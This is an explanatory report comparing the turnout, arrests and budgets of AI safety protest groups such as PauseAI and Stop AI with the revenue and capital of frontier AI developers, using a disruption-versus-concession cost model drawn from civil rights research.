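# AI safety protest compared with the resources of frontier AI developers

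## The groups, the companies and the two costs

AI safety protest is public action by people who believe that the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction, and who want the companies building those systems to slow down or stop. Protesters have marched, gone on hunger strike and blocked office doors. The movement is young. PauseAI, one of its main groups, started in 2023, and Irreplaceable launched in August 2026.

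The protesters target frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are the usual examples, but the category has no exact boundary. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of "frontier AI companies" asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of AI progress. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Thinking Machines, a much smaller firm.

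The groups are poor and the companies are rich. When a company decides whether to give in, though, its managers compare how much the campaign is costing them with how much they would lose by doing what it wants, not the group's budget with the company's revenue. A tiny group that asks for something cheap might therefore win where a much larger one fails because it asks the company to give up its whole business.

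### What the groups want

PauseAI has organised groups in more than 15 countries. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes say the group publicly demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development, ultimately under a binding international treaty. Fournes runs PauseAI. PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leadership. PauseAI holds lawful protests and organises voters to press their representatives. It sometimes briefs politicians itself, but leaves most of that to policy organisations. Da Rui and Fournes describe the protests as a way of showing politicians how many people care, so costing the companies money is not really their purpose.

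Stop AI wants more, and its members are willing to break the law to get it. Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that its founders met through PauseAI and started their own group around 2024 because PauseAI does not allow civil disobedience. Members have blocked the entrances of office buildings and chained doors shut. The group commits itself to non-violence. In its written proposal, Stop AI calls on governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or beats people at most mental work), disband the companies devoted to building it, and destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Morgan reports that by February 2026 Stop AI had spent some months regrouping after an internal split.

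Stop the AI Race organises marches with a single demand, that the chief executive of every major lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. Sloan, who joined one of its marches from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's, wrote that he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general, but came because the group had an objective that someone could conceivably meet.

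Irreplaceable is the broadest of the four groups. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions founded it. It demands "a say" (public control over how and where AI gets used), "a stake" (an economy that serves more people than AI executives) and "a slowdown" (a ban on developing systems that pose existential risks). Its complaints include layoffs, electricity bills and children's safety as well as catastrophe. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets January 1, 2030 as the date for binding federal rules and devotes 2027 to building a coalition of labour, consumer, child safety and climate organisations. The groups overlap in practice. A Stop the AI Race organiser also spoke at Irreplaceable's October 2026 rally outside OpenAI's headquarters.

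Most of these demands go to governments. Stop the AI Race, which addresses companies, is the clear exception, though PauseAI's British branch has sometimes addressed them too. According to PauseAI's announcement (2026), marchers in London in February 2026 wanted chief executives to say publicly that they support a pause.

### Pausing and pacing

A pause halts the training of more capable models but usually leaves existing models in service, so a company that pauses can keep selling them. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how one company might pause alone. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities. It would move the affected staff to product work and to alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended) instead of firing them. If its pause did not lead others to pause, it would start training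 again.

PauseAI (2024) proposed banning the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone could guarantee their safety, and creating an international agency to approve large training runs. The GPT-4 threshold is out of date because leading models passed it long ago, but a halt on new training is still the core of the demand.

Pacing is a milder measure that limits how fast capabilities advance without halting training. The word became prominent in 2026, partly through Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing model improvement so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and added that "progress will still seem fast". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace that September.

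This does not mean that the companies have accepted what PauseAI wants. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and thinks it can be built safely. Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal with China. The two seem to disagree mainly about how long safety will take. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China could cover, and he reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough.

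### Disruption cost and concession cost

The idea that targets of protest weigh two kinds of cost comes from Joseph Luders, a political scientist who studied why some targets of the US civil rights movement gave way while others held out. "Local Struggles", a chapter in his 2010 book *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*, uses case studies of local campaigns to trace how targets weighed these costs.

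Disruption cost is what a company loses because of a protest campaign, through lost sales, delays, security, staff time and resignations. Concession cost is what it loses by doing what the campaign demands. In 1960, the owner of a whites-only lunch counter faced disruption when black students occupied the seats and customers stayed away. If he conceded and served everyone, he might lose white customers who refused to eat there afterwards. Third parties (anyone other than the protesters and the company) can add to either cost, so a target also has to guess what they will do. In Luders's account, the two costs vary because some targets are more exposed than others to a given tactic or demand.

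*Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) traces the argument to work Luders published in 2006 and 2010 and restates its rule that a movement has to make the costs of disruption outweigh the costs of concession. Its comparison of 334 Southern cities is some of the better evidence that protest can do this. Sit-ins in 1960 made a city's lunch counters much more likely to desegregate, even after accounting for local conditions that encourage protest. Desegregation was also more likely where the movement's constituency had economic leverage, as Luders's account would predict.

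The sit-ins are a favourable case, though, because students occupied the seats the shop made its money from, and the change they wanted let the shop stay in business. Biggs and Andrews point out that most studies relating protest to later legislation find no direct effect, and that research showing protests can hurt a company does not establish that the harm was enough to make it concede.

Luders's rule is verbal. A simple version in symbols, which is not his own, is that a company gives way when

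**p × d × T > C**

where:

- *p* is the chance that the campaign lasts, as the company's managers see it;
- *d* is the company's loss per month while the campaign lasts;
- *T* is the number of months the managers plan for;
- *C* is the expected cost of conceding, over the same months.

The left side is expected disruption cost and the right side is concession cost. The break-even point is the scale of protest at which the two are equal.

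Take an invented shoe shop. Campaigners want the owner to drop a supplier, and their boycott costs her $4,000 a month in lost profit. She plans a year ahead and gives the boycott an even chance of lasting that long, so her expected loss is 0.5 × $4,000 × 12 = $24,000. Changing suppliers would cost her $30,000 over the year. She holds out. Two months later the pickets are still there, and she now puts the chance of another full year at 0.8. The expected loss rises to $38,400 and she gives way, although the boycott is costing her no more per month than it did at the start. (Her break-even point is a chance of 0.625.)

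In this account, a campaign either lasts the whole period or ends at once, but a real one might fade after four months. The account also assumes that conceding ends the protests. That may not hold for a frontier developer facing several groups with different demands. A company that paused training to satisfy PauseAI would still be running the models that Stop AI wants destroyed, and could expect protests from Stop AI.

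The rule has two limits, even as a rough guide. The first is that managers act on estimates, which can be badly wrong. Biggs and Andrews note that many white business and political leaders first expected the sit-ins to "fizzle", which amounts to a very low estimate of *p*. By May 1960 one store manager said he saw no sign of an end. Like the shoe shop's owner, he had revised his estimate because the protesters kept coming back. For a frontier developer, *C* is probably harder to estimate than *p*, because most of *C* is future sales of models that do not exist yet.

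The other limit is that *C* depends on which demand the company is answering. If the shoe shop's campaigners had asked the owner only to let the supplier's contract run out, at a cost of $10,000, she would have agreed on the first day. For AI companies, *C* varies enormously between demands. A chief executive could meet the London marchers' demand with a public statement. Stop the AI Race wants a promise that costs little until every rival makes it too. A pause puts future products at risk, and Stop AI's programme would end the business altogether.

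Demands that require little of a company are not always easy to win, however. Irving argues that a conditional promise to pause is not strictly easier to get from a company than a pause. To keep such a promise, managers have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing, which companies tend not to do.

*C* also depends on who else concedes. A store owner who desegregated alone risked losing white customers to nearby stores, and that risk shrank if all the stores desegregated together. In Austin, the managers of two national chains, Woolworths and Kress, would not desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them, because they did not want to be singled out as "Yankee Merchants". In Nashville, six stores addressed the problem by desegregating on the same day, on a trial basis and with no advance press coverage.

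Frontier developers are in a similar position. In a unilateral slowdown, one developer slows while its rivals carry on, and it can lose customers to a better model. A coordinated slowdown, in which the leading developers slow together under an agreement or a law, mostly avoids that loss. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus forming among AI's builders that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". *Pacing the Frontier*, by AI company employees, made much the same point about competitive pressure. PauseAI likewise wants a treaty because it does not expect companies to pause for long while others continue.

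A company's resources matter to the rule in two ways. First, they let it absorb disruption. The shoe shop's owner might have to give in well before her break-even point if she had no savings and could not pay the rent, whereas a company with plenty of cash can wait for the campaign to collapse. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, found something similar in US corporate boycotts between 1990 and 2005, where spare resources helped a company avoid a fall in its share price when a boycott began. Larger companies, however, were more vulnerable to both a fall in share price and national press coverage.

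Second, a company's resources indicate how much it would be giving up. Investors put billions into a frontier developer because they expect its next models to earn far more than its current ones, and a pause would delay or forfeit those earnings. The capital that would let OpenAI or Anthropic withstand a boycott is therefore also a sign that *C* is large, at least for demands that affect the training of new models.

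## Turnout, arrests and money on the protest side

How long a campaign lasts, and how much it can cost a company per month, depends on the people behind it, and so far there are few. The London march of 28 February 2026, the largest AI safety protest up to that date, had about 300 people at its peak. PauseAI ran for its first three years on less than $600,000.

The table lists the main actions since 2023. A dash means no figure.

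| Date | Place | Organiser | Main concern | Turnout | Who counted | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Brussels | PauseAI | Catastrophic risk | — | — | — |
| 2024 and 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop AI | Catastrophic risk | — | — | Some |
| Summer 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI UK | Catastrophic risk | A few dozen | Press | — |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco; Google DeepMind, London | Individual hunger strikers | Catastrophic risk | 3 | — | — |
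| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Mixed | About 300 at peak, 500 over the day | Press (peak), organisers (day) | — |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Catastrophic risk | Nearly 200 | Press | — |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Catastrophic risk | "Hundreds" | Press | — |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities | Irreplaceable | Mixed | About two dozen at OpenAI | Press | — |
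| 14 November 2026 | Several cities | — | — | — | — | — |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop AI and others | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 | Press | 4 |
| 19 November 2026 | Nasdaq, New York | Stop Funding Billionaires and others | Pensions, military use, water | — | — | At least 4 |

### Why the counts differ

Estimates of turnout in London run from "a couple of hundred" to 500. The most useful account, Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, is by a reporter who was there and puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak. The figure of 500 comes from Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns against present-day harms from AI and organised the march with PauseAI's British branch. The group counted everyone who came at any point in the day, including people at an assembly after the march, where participants discussed their fears about AI in small groups.

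A protest's peak attendance and its total for the day can differ and both be right. If 300 people march, and 200 of them go home before 200 others arrive for the assembly, then 500 people have taken part, but never more than 300 at once. The peak is better for comparing protests. It is also better for judging disruption, because it limits how much of a street or an entrance the crowd can fill. The day's total is a better guide to how many people the organisers can reach.

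Organisers have a reason to overstate turnout, so a reporter's figure is usually safer. In London, that incentive made little difference. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300" marchers on the day of the march, and PauseAI UK later told potential donors "around 300", although a larger number would have helped it.

Nearly 200 people marched on 21 March from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, according to *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Dada, 2026). *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) gives the turnout for the 11 July march only as "hundreds", which could mean 200 or 800, so that march may have been much bigger than London's or a little smaller.

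News coverage of protests held in many cities at once often gives the number of cities, which can make turnout seem larger than it was. Irreplaceable's walkouts on 20 October reached 50 US cities and a number of college campuses, but KQED found about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If every city had drawn a crowd of that size, total turnout would have been around 1,200 (50 × 24). The true total could be well above that, since a walkout on a large campus might be much bigger than a weekday rally outside an office.

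The march of 14 November also took place in several cities. Its San Francisco leg probably went to Anthropic's office. The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) reports that the protest there on 19 November was at least the second within a week.

In 2025 PauseAI described a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office as the "largest AI safety protest ever". This seems to be the protest that Transformer says drew just a few dozen people. PauseAI may well have been right, because earlier protests were smaller.

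### Outside Anthropic on 19 November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in the largest public offering ever. More than 100 people protested that day outside the company's headquarters on Howard Street, according to both Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Some protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. The crowd included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives".

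Around noon, according to The San Francisco Focal, dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway. Private security guards failed to persuade them to leave, and police made arrests at about 2:30 pm. On that timing, which rests on a rather thin source, the protesters obstructed the entrance for up to two and a half hours. (What a blockade costs the company is a separate matter, and a small one for an afternoon like this.)

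Police lieutenant Mark Moreno told Pho that four protesters had been arrested and that each would get a ticket and a court date and then go free. One of them was Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI. Other early counts were less exact. Pho saw at least four protesters in handcuffs, and KQED wrote "around four". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Draws San Francisco Protest Over Human Control of AI* (2026), relaying KQED, added that the police department would confirm only that it had made arrests, not how many or on what charges.

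The crowd had shrunk a lot by the time of the arrests, so a reporter who arrived at 2:30 pm, when there was most to photograph, would have described a much smaller protest than one who came at noon.

Police in New York arrested at least four more people that day, but adding the two figures together would be misleading because the New York protesters' main concern was not catastrophe from advanced AI. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) describes them rushing to block the front door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square. They mainly objected that index funds would expose ordinary people's pensions to an AI bubble. They also opposed military and police use of AI and data centres' water use, and they wanted a freeze on "reckless AI development".

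### Stop AI's blockades and the courts

Members of Stop AI blocked entrances at OpenAI's San Francisco offices in 2024 and 2025, and police arrested some of them. The resulting prosecution was still in progress in November 2025, when the city's Public Defender's Office served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a public event.

A trial may be more useful to a group like this than the blockade that led to it. A blockade inconveniences one building's workers for a few hours, but a trial can last months, and the defence can try to make the chief executive testify.

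The immediate consequences of arrest were mild, at least on 19 November. Someone who leaves with a ticket can protest again the following week, and persistence leads managers to expect a longer campaign. Reichstadter is the clearest example of such persistence, having co-founded a group, gone on hunger strike and joined a blockade in little more than two years.

But few others have shown that much commitment. The lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960 had many students who could replace those whom police arrested. Stop AI has far fewer people to draw on. Managers at OpenAI or Anthropic could be right if they expect the blockades to end when a handful of people move on.

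### The hunger strikes of 2025

In early September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a documentary filmmaker, began one outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, Sheremet continued for longer, and Reichstadter's strike lasted about a month.

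The London strikers asked for less than Reichstadter did. They wanted Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that his company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Stop the AI Race later made much the same demand of every major lab.

Neither company met the strikers' demands at the time. According to PauseAI, however, Hassabis had said by February 2026 that he would support a pause in principle. It is unclear whether the hunger strike contributed to this, since interviewers had been asking chief executives about a pause anyway.

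If a three-person hunger strike works at all, it works by embarrassing managers and unsettling staff who walk past the strikers every morning, since it can do little to the company's revenue. Turnout is therefore a poor measure of its effect.

### Protests about catastrophe and protests about everything else

Some people in these crowds came for reasons other than catastrophic risk. PauseAI's British branch says that PauseAI and Pull the Plug had equal numbers at the London march, which would mean about 150 people from each group. Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators who were angry that AI companies had copied their work, and heard frequent complaints about data centres and water. A few people were more like earlier AI safety campaigners, including one with a master's degree in computational intelligence who worried about human extinction. Most of those the reporter asked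 had not been following that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the organisers had evidently reached people beyond the usual AI safety campaigners.

Irreplaceable's walkouts were broader again. Some of the signs outside OpenAI in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", KQED reported.

The San Francisco marches in March and July and the protest on 19 November were more clearly about catastrophe, but their crowds were mixed too. Members of QuitGPT, which runs a boycott of ChatGPT, joined the first march, and some protesters outside Anthropic were worried about a financial bubble. These events and PauseAI's half of the London crowd suggest that catastrophic risk alone can bring out between 100 and a few hundred people in one city on one day.

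Protesters' motives hardly affect how much disruption they cause. Someone sitting in an entrance blocks it whether they fear extinction or a higher water bill. But motives matter a great deal when a company considers a concession, because it wants the protests to end in return. An illustrator who objects that AI companies have taken her work would still object if Anthropic halted its next training run. Broad coalitions can therefore increase the pressure on a company while making any one concession less likely to relieve it.

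PauseAI's leaders hope that people who arrive with other worries will come to demand a pause too, and they say this happened at the assembly in London. It may have, but the people who stayed for an assembly run partly by PauseAI were probably the most open to persuasion.

### Is turnout growing?

PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months since it began. If a crowd grows from *N*₁ to *N*₂ people over *t* months, its doubling time is

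**t ÷ log₂(N₂ ÷ N₁)**

A crowd that goes from 50 to 200 in 14 months, for example, has doubled twice, so its doubling time is seven months. The table below shows doubling times for the protests with usable counts. "A few dozen" could mean 30 or 60, and "hundreds" covers a wider range still, so the table uses more than one value for each.

| Comparison | Turnout | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
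| London, summer 2025 to February 2026 | 30 to 300 | 8 | 2.4 months |
| The same, with a larger starting crowd | 60 to 300 | 8 | 3.4 months |
| The same, counting only PauseAI's half in 2026 | 60 to 150 | 8 | 6.1 months |
| San Francisco, March to July 2026 | 200 to 300 | 3.7 | 6.3 months |
| The same, with a larger July crowd | 200 to 600 | 3.7 | 2.3 months |
| San Francisco, March to November 2026 | Nearly 200 to more than 100 | 8 | No growth |

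With so few data points, the estimated doubling time depends almost entirely on which two protests one compares and how one interprets a reporter's adjective. A doubling time of seven months also fits PauseAI UK's history poorly. Given a crowd of 300 in February 2026, it implies about 120 people in May 2025, but the group's largest protest by around that time had drawn fewer than 50. Attendance seems to have stayed low for two years and then jumped when PauseAI joined with Pull the Plug. A group can double its crowd once by adding a partner of equal size, but to double it again the same way it would need a partner twice as large.

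Extending the trend gives about 700 people by mid-November 2026. The protest on 19 November drew far fewer, but the comparison is not very fair because that protest was in another city, in a week of heavy rain, and on a Thursday, while the big marches were all on Saturdays.

Large protests are also more likely to be recorded, because journalists write about them and organisers publicise them, while a rally of eight people leaves little trace. A list of well-known protests will therefore tend to overstate the movement's growth.

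It is fairly clear that AI safety protests were much larger in 2026 than in 2023 or 2024, and that organisers in both London and San Francisco can now bring out more than 100 people. It is much less clear whether the protests grew during 2026. PauseAI UK was aiming for a protest at least twice the size of the February march, and an independent count of 600 people or more in London would be better evidence of growth than any of the doubling times above.

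### Budgets, staff and donors

PauseAI's central organisation is a Dutch foundation whose board members work unpaid. It had received about €715,000 (a little over $800,000) in donations by December 2025. Its leaders said in mid-2026 that everything it had done since 2023 had cost less than $600,000. The two figures probably differ because the first is income and the second is closer to spending.

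For most of that time volunteers did nearly all the work. In 2025 PauseAI advertised four paid posts, and by early 2026 a small paid team had taken over from a leadership group of around twenty people. In December 2025 PauseAI was trying to raise €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month each for a year. About 200 people apply to volunteer every month, and PauseAI's leaders say that a lack of money limits them more than a lack of volunteers.

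In mid-2026, PauseAI expected its money to run out in October. It estimated that it would need $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to expand as planned. Its foundation cannot easily save for a long campaign, because PauseAI's *Legal Information* commits the foundation to holding no more capital than its planned activities reasonably require.

PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year. The central organisation used to pay for all of this but promised funding only until the end of June 2026, after which the British group had to find its own donors. Around that time, PauseAI UK reported that it had about three months' money left and had raised around £13,000 in the previous two months, or £6,500 a month against costs of about £8,300. At that rate, its money would have lasted more than a year, but donations may not have continued at the same pace, because a group's first appeal to its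 friends is usually the easiest.

It is unclear whether either organisation closed its funding gap in the second half of 2026. Having only a few months of funding left may be less alarming than it sounds, since these groups have nearly run out of money before. Late in 2024, PauseAI US said it had funding only until the end of the year. It survived after an appeal raised $100,000.

That appeal also shows how few people the American group relied on. One donor, Greg Colbourn, gave one bitcoin, which would have been most of the total at late-2024 prices. He said he intended to give a similar amount to PauseAI's central organisation and complained that the big funders of AI safety were still "overwhelmingly focused" on technical work.

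With three full-time employees, PauseAI US planned to spend $260,000 a year on salaries, about $24,000 on running costs and between $7,500 and $15,000 on events. Protests appear to cost little, since the group planned one each quarter and its events budget allows less than $4,000 for each. Its main expense is the staff who recruit volunteers and lobby politicians between protests.

The largest known recent grant to PauseAI US came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies. The institute's notice *PauseAI US* (2026), published in May, lists $200,000 to raise public awareness and build community engagement. This would cover about two-thirds of the yearly budget that PauseAI US set out in 2024, so a single funder's decision could determine whether the group has three employees or one.

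Small donors would make the groups less fragile, and there are some signs of this support. PauseAI's French branch has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff. But some people who might give larger amounts want to remain anonymous, for instance because they work at an AI company and fear retaliation. Anonymous donations let critics accuse a protest group of being a front for someone else.

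The central organisation and the British and American groups together need around $700,000 a year to keep going, based on the budgets they describe. Stop AI, Stop the AI Race and Irreplaceable would add to that. Irreplaceable might eventually add the most, because leaders of national labour unions helped found it, and unions collect monthly dues from their members.

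## Revenue, capital and growth on the developers' side

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. That is around $700,000 every five and a half minutes, which is what the PauseAI groups together need for a year.

The table gives the latest figures for four frontier developers. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, belongs to SpaceX. A dash means there is no figure.

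| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96bn | $10bn | $127.6bn | $7.56bn (AI segment) |
| Growth on a year earlier | 1,127% | About 160% | 25% | About 830% (AI segment) |
| Operating profit or loss | −$0.57bn | −$10.9bn | +$40.6bn | — |
| Cash, 30 September | $146.6bn, including a credit line | — | — | — |
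| Latest money raised | $81.3bn (November) | $15bn so far (November) | $84.8bn (June) | About $75bn (June) |
| Valuation | About $1.75tn | $1.25tn | About $3.6tn (estimate) | About $1.95tn |
| Future commitments | $895.4bn, nearly all compute | — | $924.4bn of purchases, $130.5bn of leases | — |
| Capital spending in the quarter | — | — | $51.4bn | $16.44bn (AI segment) |
| Other large businesses | None | None | Search, advertising, cloud | Rockets, satellite internet |
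| Basis of the quarterly figures | Filed | Press reports | Filed | Filed |

### Where the figures come from

Auditors sign off a company's annual accounts, not its quarterly ones, so none of the quarterly figures has an audit behind it.

Anthropic's figures are the most detailed, because a US company has to disclose its finances before it sells shares to the public. It filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later to add third-quarter results. The amendment replaced some widely quoted numbers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which used the first version, put compute commitments (contracts to pay for computing capacity over coming years) at roughly $800 billion and money on hand at $131 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the amended totals as $895.4 billion and $146.6 billion. The $146.6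 billion includes an available credit line, so not all of it is cash. Revenue was $16.956 billion, slightly above the $16.8 billion in early press reports, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

The share listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic may not have received all of it, because some existing shareholders also planned to sell stock in the listing, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company would receive nothing from those sales. The market value of $1.75 trillion is based on the first day's closing price, which ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives as $97.17 a share. The shares had opened that morning at a price that valued the company at $2.01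 trillion. The valuation fell by $260 billion within hours with no change in the business, so any effect of a protest on the share price would be very hard to detect.

OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish accounts. The $10 billion figure for its third-quarter revenue comes from a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Both rely on an unnamed person familiar with the matter, possibly the same one. The figure is probably right, since OpenAI gave it to investors on a call, but the company's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) is less certain. In October OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore,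 2026).

The journalist Ed Zitron reported OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the company never filed, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the accounts' main figures as revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI's operating losses in the second and third quarters of 2026 came to $21 billion.

Alphabet publishes no separate revenue for Google DeepMind, so readers can learn little about the lab from Alphabet's figures. Google Services, which is mostly search and advertising, brought in $96.3 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion in third-quarter revenue, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Cloud brought in most of the rest, partly by renting computers to other AI companies. Alphabet's commitments are just as mixed, including video rights as well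 as chips, servers and electricity, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

Alphabet's market value after its results was about $3.6 trillion, an estimate that multiplies its share price by the number of shares implied by its earnings. Xinhua reports a profit of $26.17 billion for common shareholders, or $2.12 a share, which implies about 12.3 billion shares. The share price fell to $290.91 after the results, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese news report.

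SpaceX does report its AI business separately. The revenue and capital spending in the table come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Much of that revenue doesn't come from xAI's own models. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth partly to computing leases and the purchase of Cursor, a coding tool. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. If it paid the full rate all quarter, that was $3.75 billion, or about half of the segment's revenue. Adding up the four companies' revenues would therefore count some money twice, first when Anthropic's customers pay Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays SpaceX.

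### Revenue per minute

The third quarter has 92 days, or 132,480 minutes. Anthropic's revenue per minute was therefore

**$16,956 million ÷ 132,480 ≈ $128,000**

or about $184 million a day. PauseAI UK's yearly budget, roughly $130,000, equals about one minute of Anthropic's revenue.

For OpenAI, $10 billion over 132,480 minutes (92 days) is about $75,000 a minute. PauseAI UK's budget equals about one and three-quarter minutes at that rate.

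The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is partly due to accounting. Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). In a hypothetical sale where the customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and OpenAI's gives $80, although either company would keep $80.

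A year earlier, Anthropic's revenue was $1,382 million for the quarter, or about $10,400 a minute, so PauseAI UK's current budget would have equalled twelve and a half minutes of revenue. The comparison depends heavily on the date of the figures, and even those from early 2026 would make the companies look much smaller than they are now.

### Growth

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September, doubling every 3.3 months on average. Its growth has slowed, with revenue rising 47% from the second quarter to the third, compared with about 144% the quarter before. At a steady 47% a quarter, revenue would double every 5.4 months. OpenAI's growth has sped up. Its revenue doubled about every 8.7 months over the year, but at the latest quarter's pace it would double in a little over five months.

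Even if attendance at PauseAI UK's protests is doubling every seven months, it was growing more slowly than either company's sales in the third quarter. Neither trend can continue for long. Anthropic's lower prices and bigger discounts reduced the quarter's increase in sales by about $600 million, and competition may force further cuts.

Fast growth also makes lost sales harder to notice than they would be at a business with flat sales. If a boycott permanently removed 1% of Anthropic's revenue, growth of 47% a quarter would make up that 1% in about two and a half days. The company would still lose around $170 million a quarter, but managers would see sales rising only slightly less steeply and might blame a rival's new model.

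### Why the ratio does not settle the matter

Dividing a group's budget by a company's revenue measures how unequal their finances are, but not how much harm one can do to the other, because a group can cause losses larger than its budget.

A single large customer might be a frontier developer's equivalent of the seats at a lunch counter. Rijo reports that about 250 of Anthropic's customers each brought in more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. If a campaign spent $20,000 and persuaded one of them to leave, Anthropic would lose at least $10 million a year in revenue, 500 times what the campaign spent. But Anthropic takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes. To reduce Anthropic's revenue for a year by 1%, at the third-quarter rate, a group with PauseAI UK's budget would have to cause losses of more than 5,000 times what it spends.

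Revenue is also a poor guide to how much a company can afford to lose, because companies spend most of it. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, more than its revenue. If a campaign had cut that revenue by 10% and expenses had stayed the same, the operating loss would have roughly quadrupled, from $0.57 billion to about $2.3 billion.

If Anthropic lost customers, some of its expenses would fall because it would need less computing. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that some of its long-term contracts have take-or-pay terms, under which it may have to pay for capacity it does not use. Of the $895.4 billion committed to suppliers, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than the $67.8 billion that four quarters like the third would bring in.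 About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030. If that includes the first year's $69.8 billion, the remainder averages $116 billion a year, about 1.7 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Anthropic needs to grow to pay its bills, so a campaign could in principle hurt it by keeping enough new customers from signing up, even if no existing customers left. But the growth required is not very demanding by recent standards. At 10% a quarter, revenue would reach $116 billion a year in less than a year and a half. Anthropic would need more revenue than that to cover its other costs, but it has been growing at more than four times the 10% rate.

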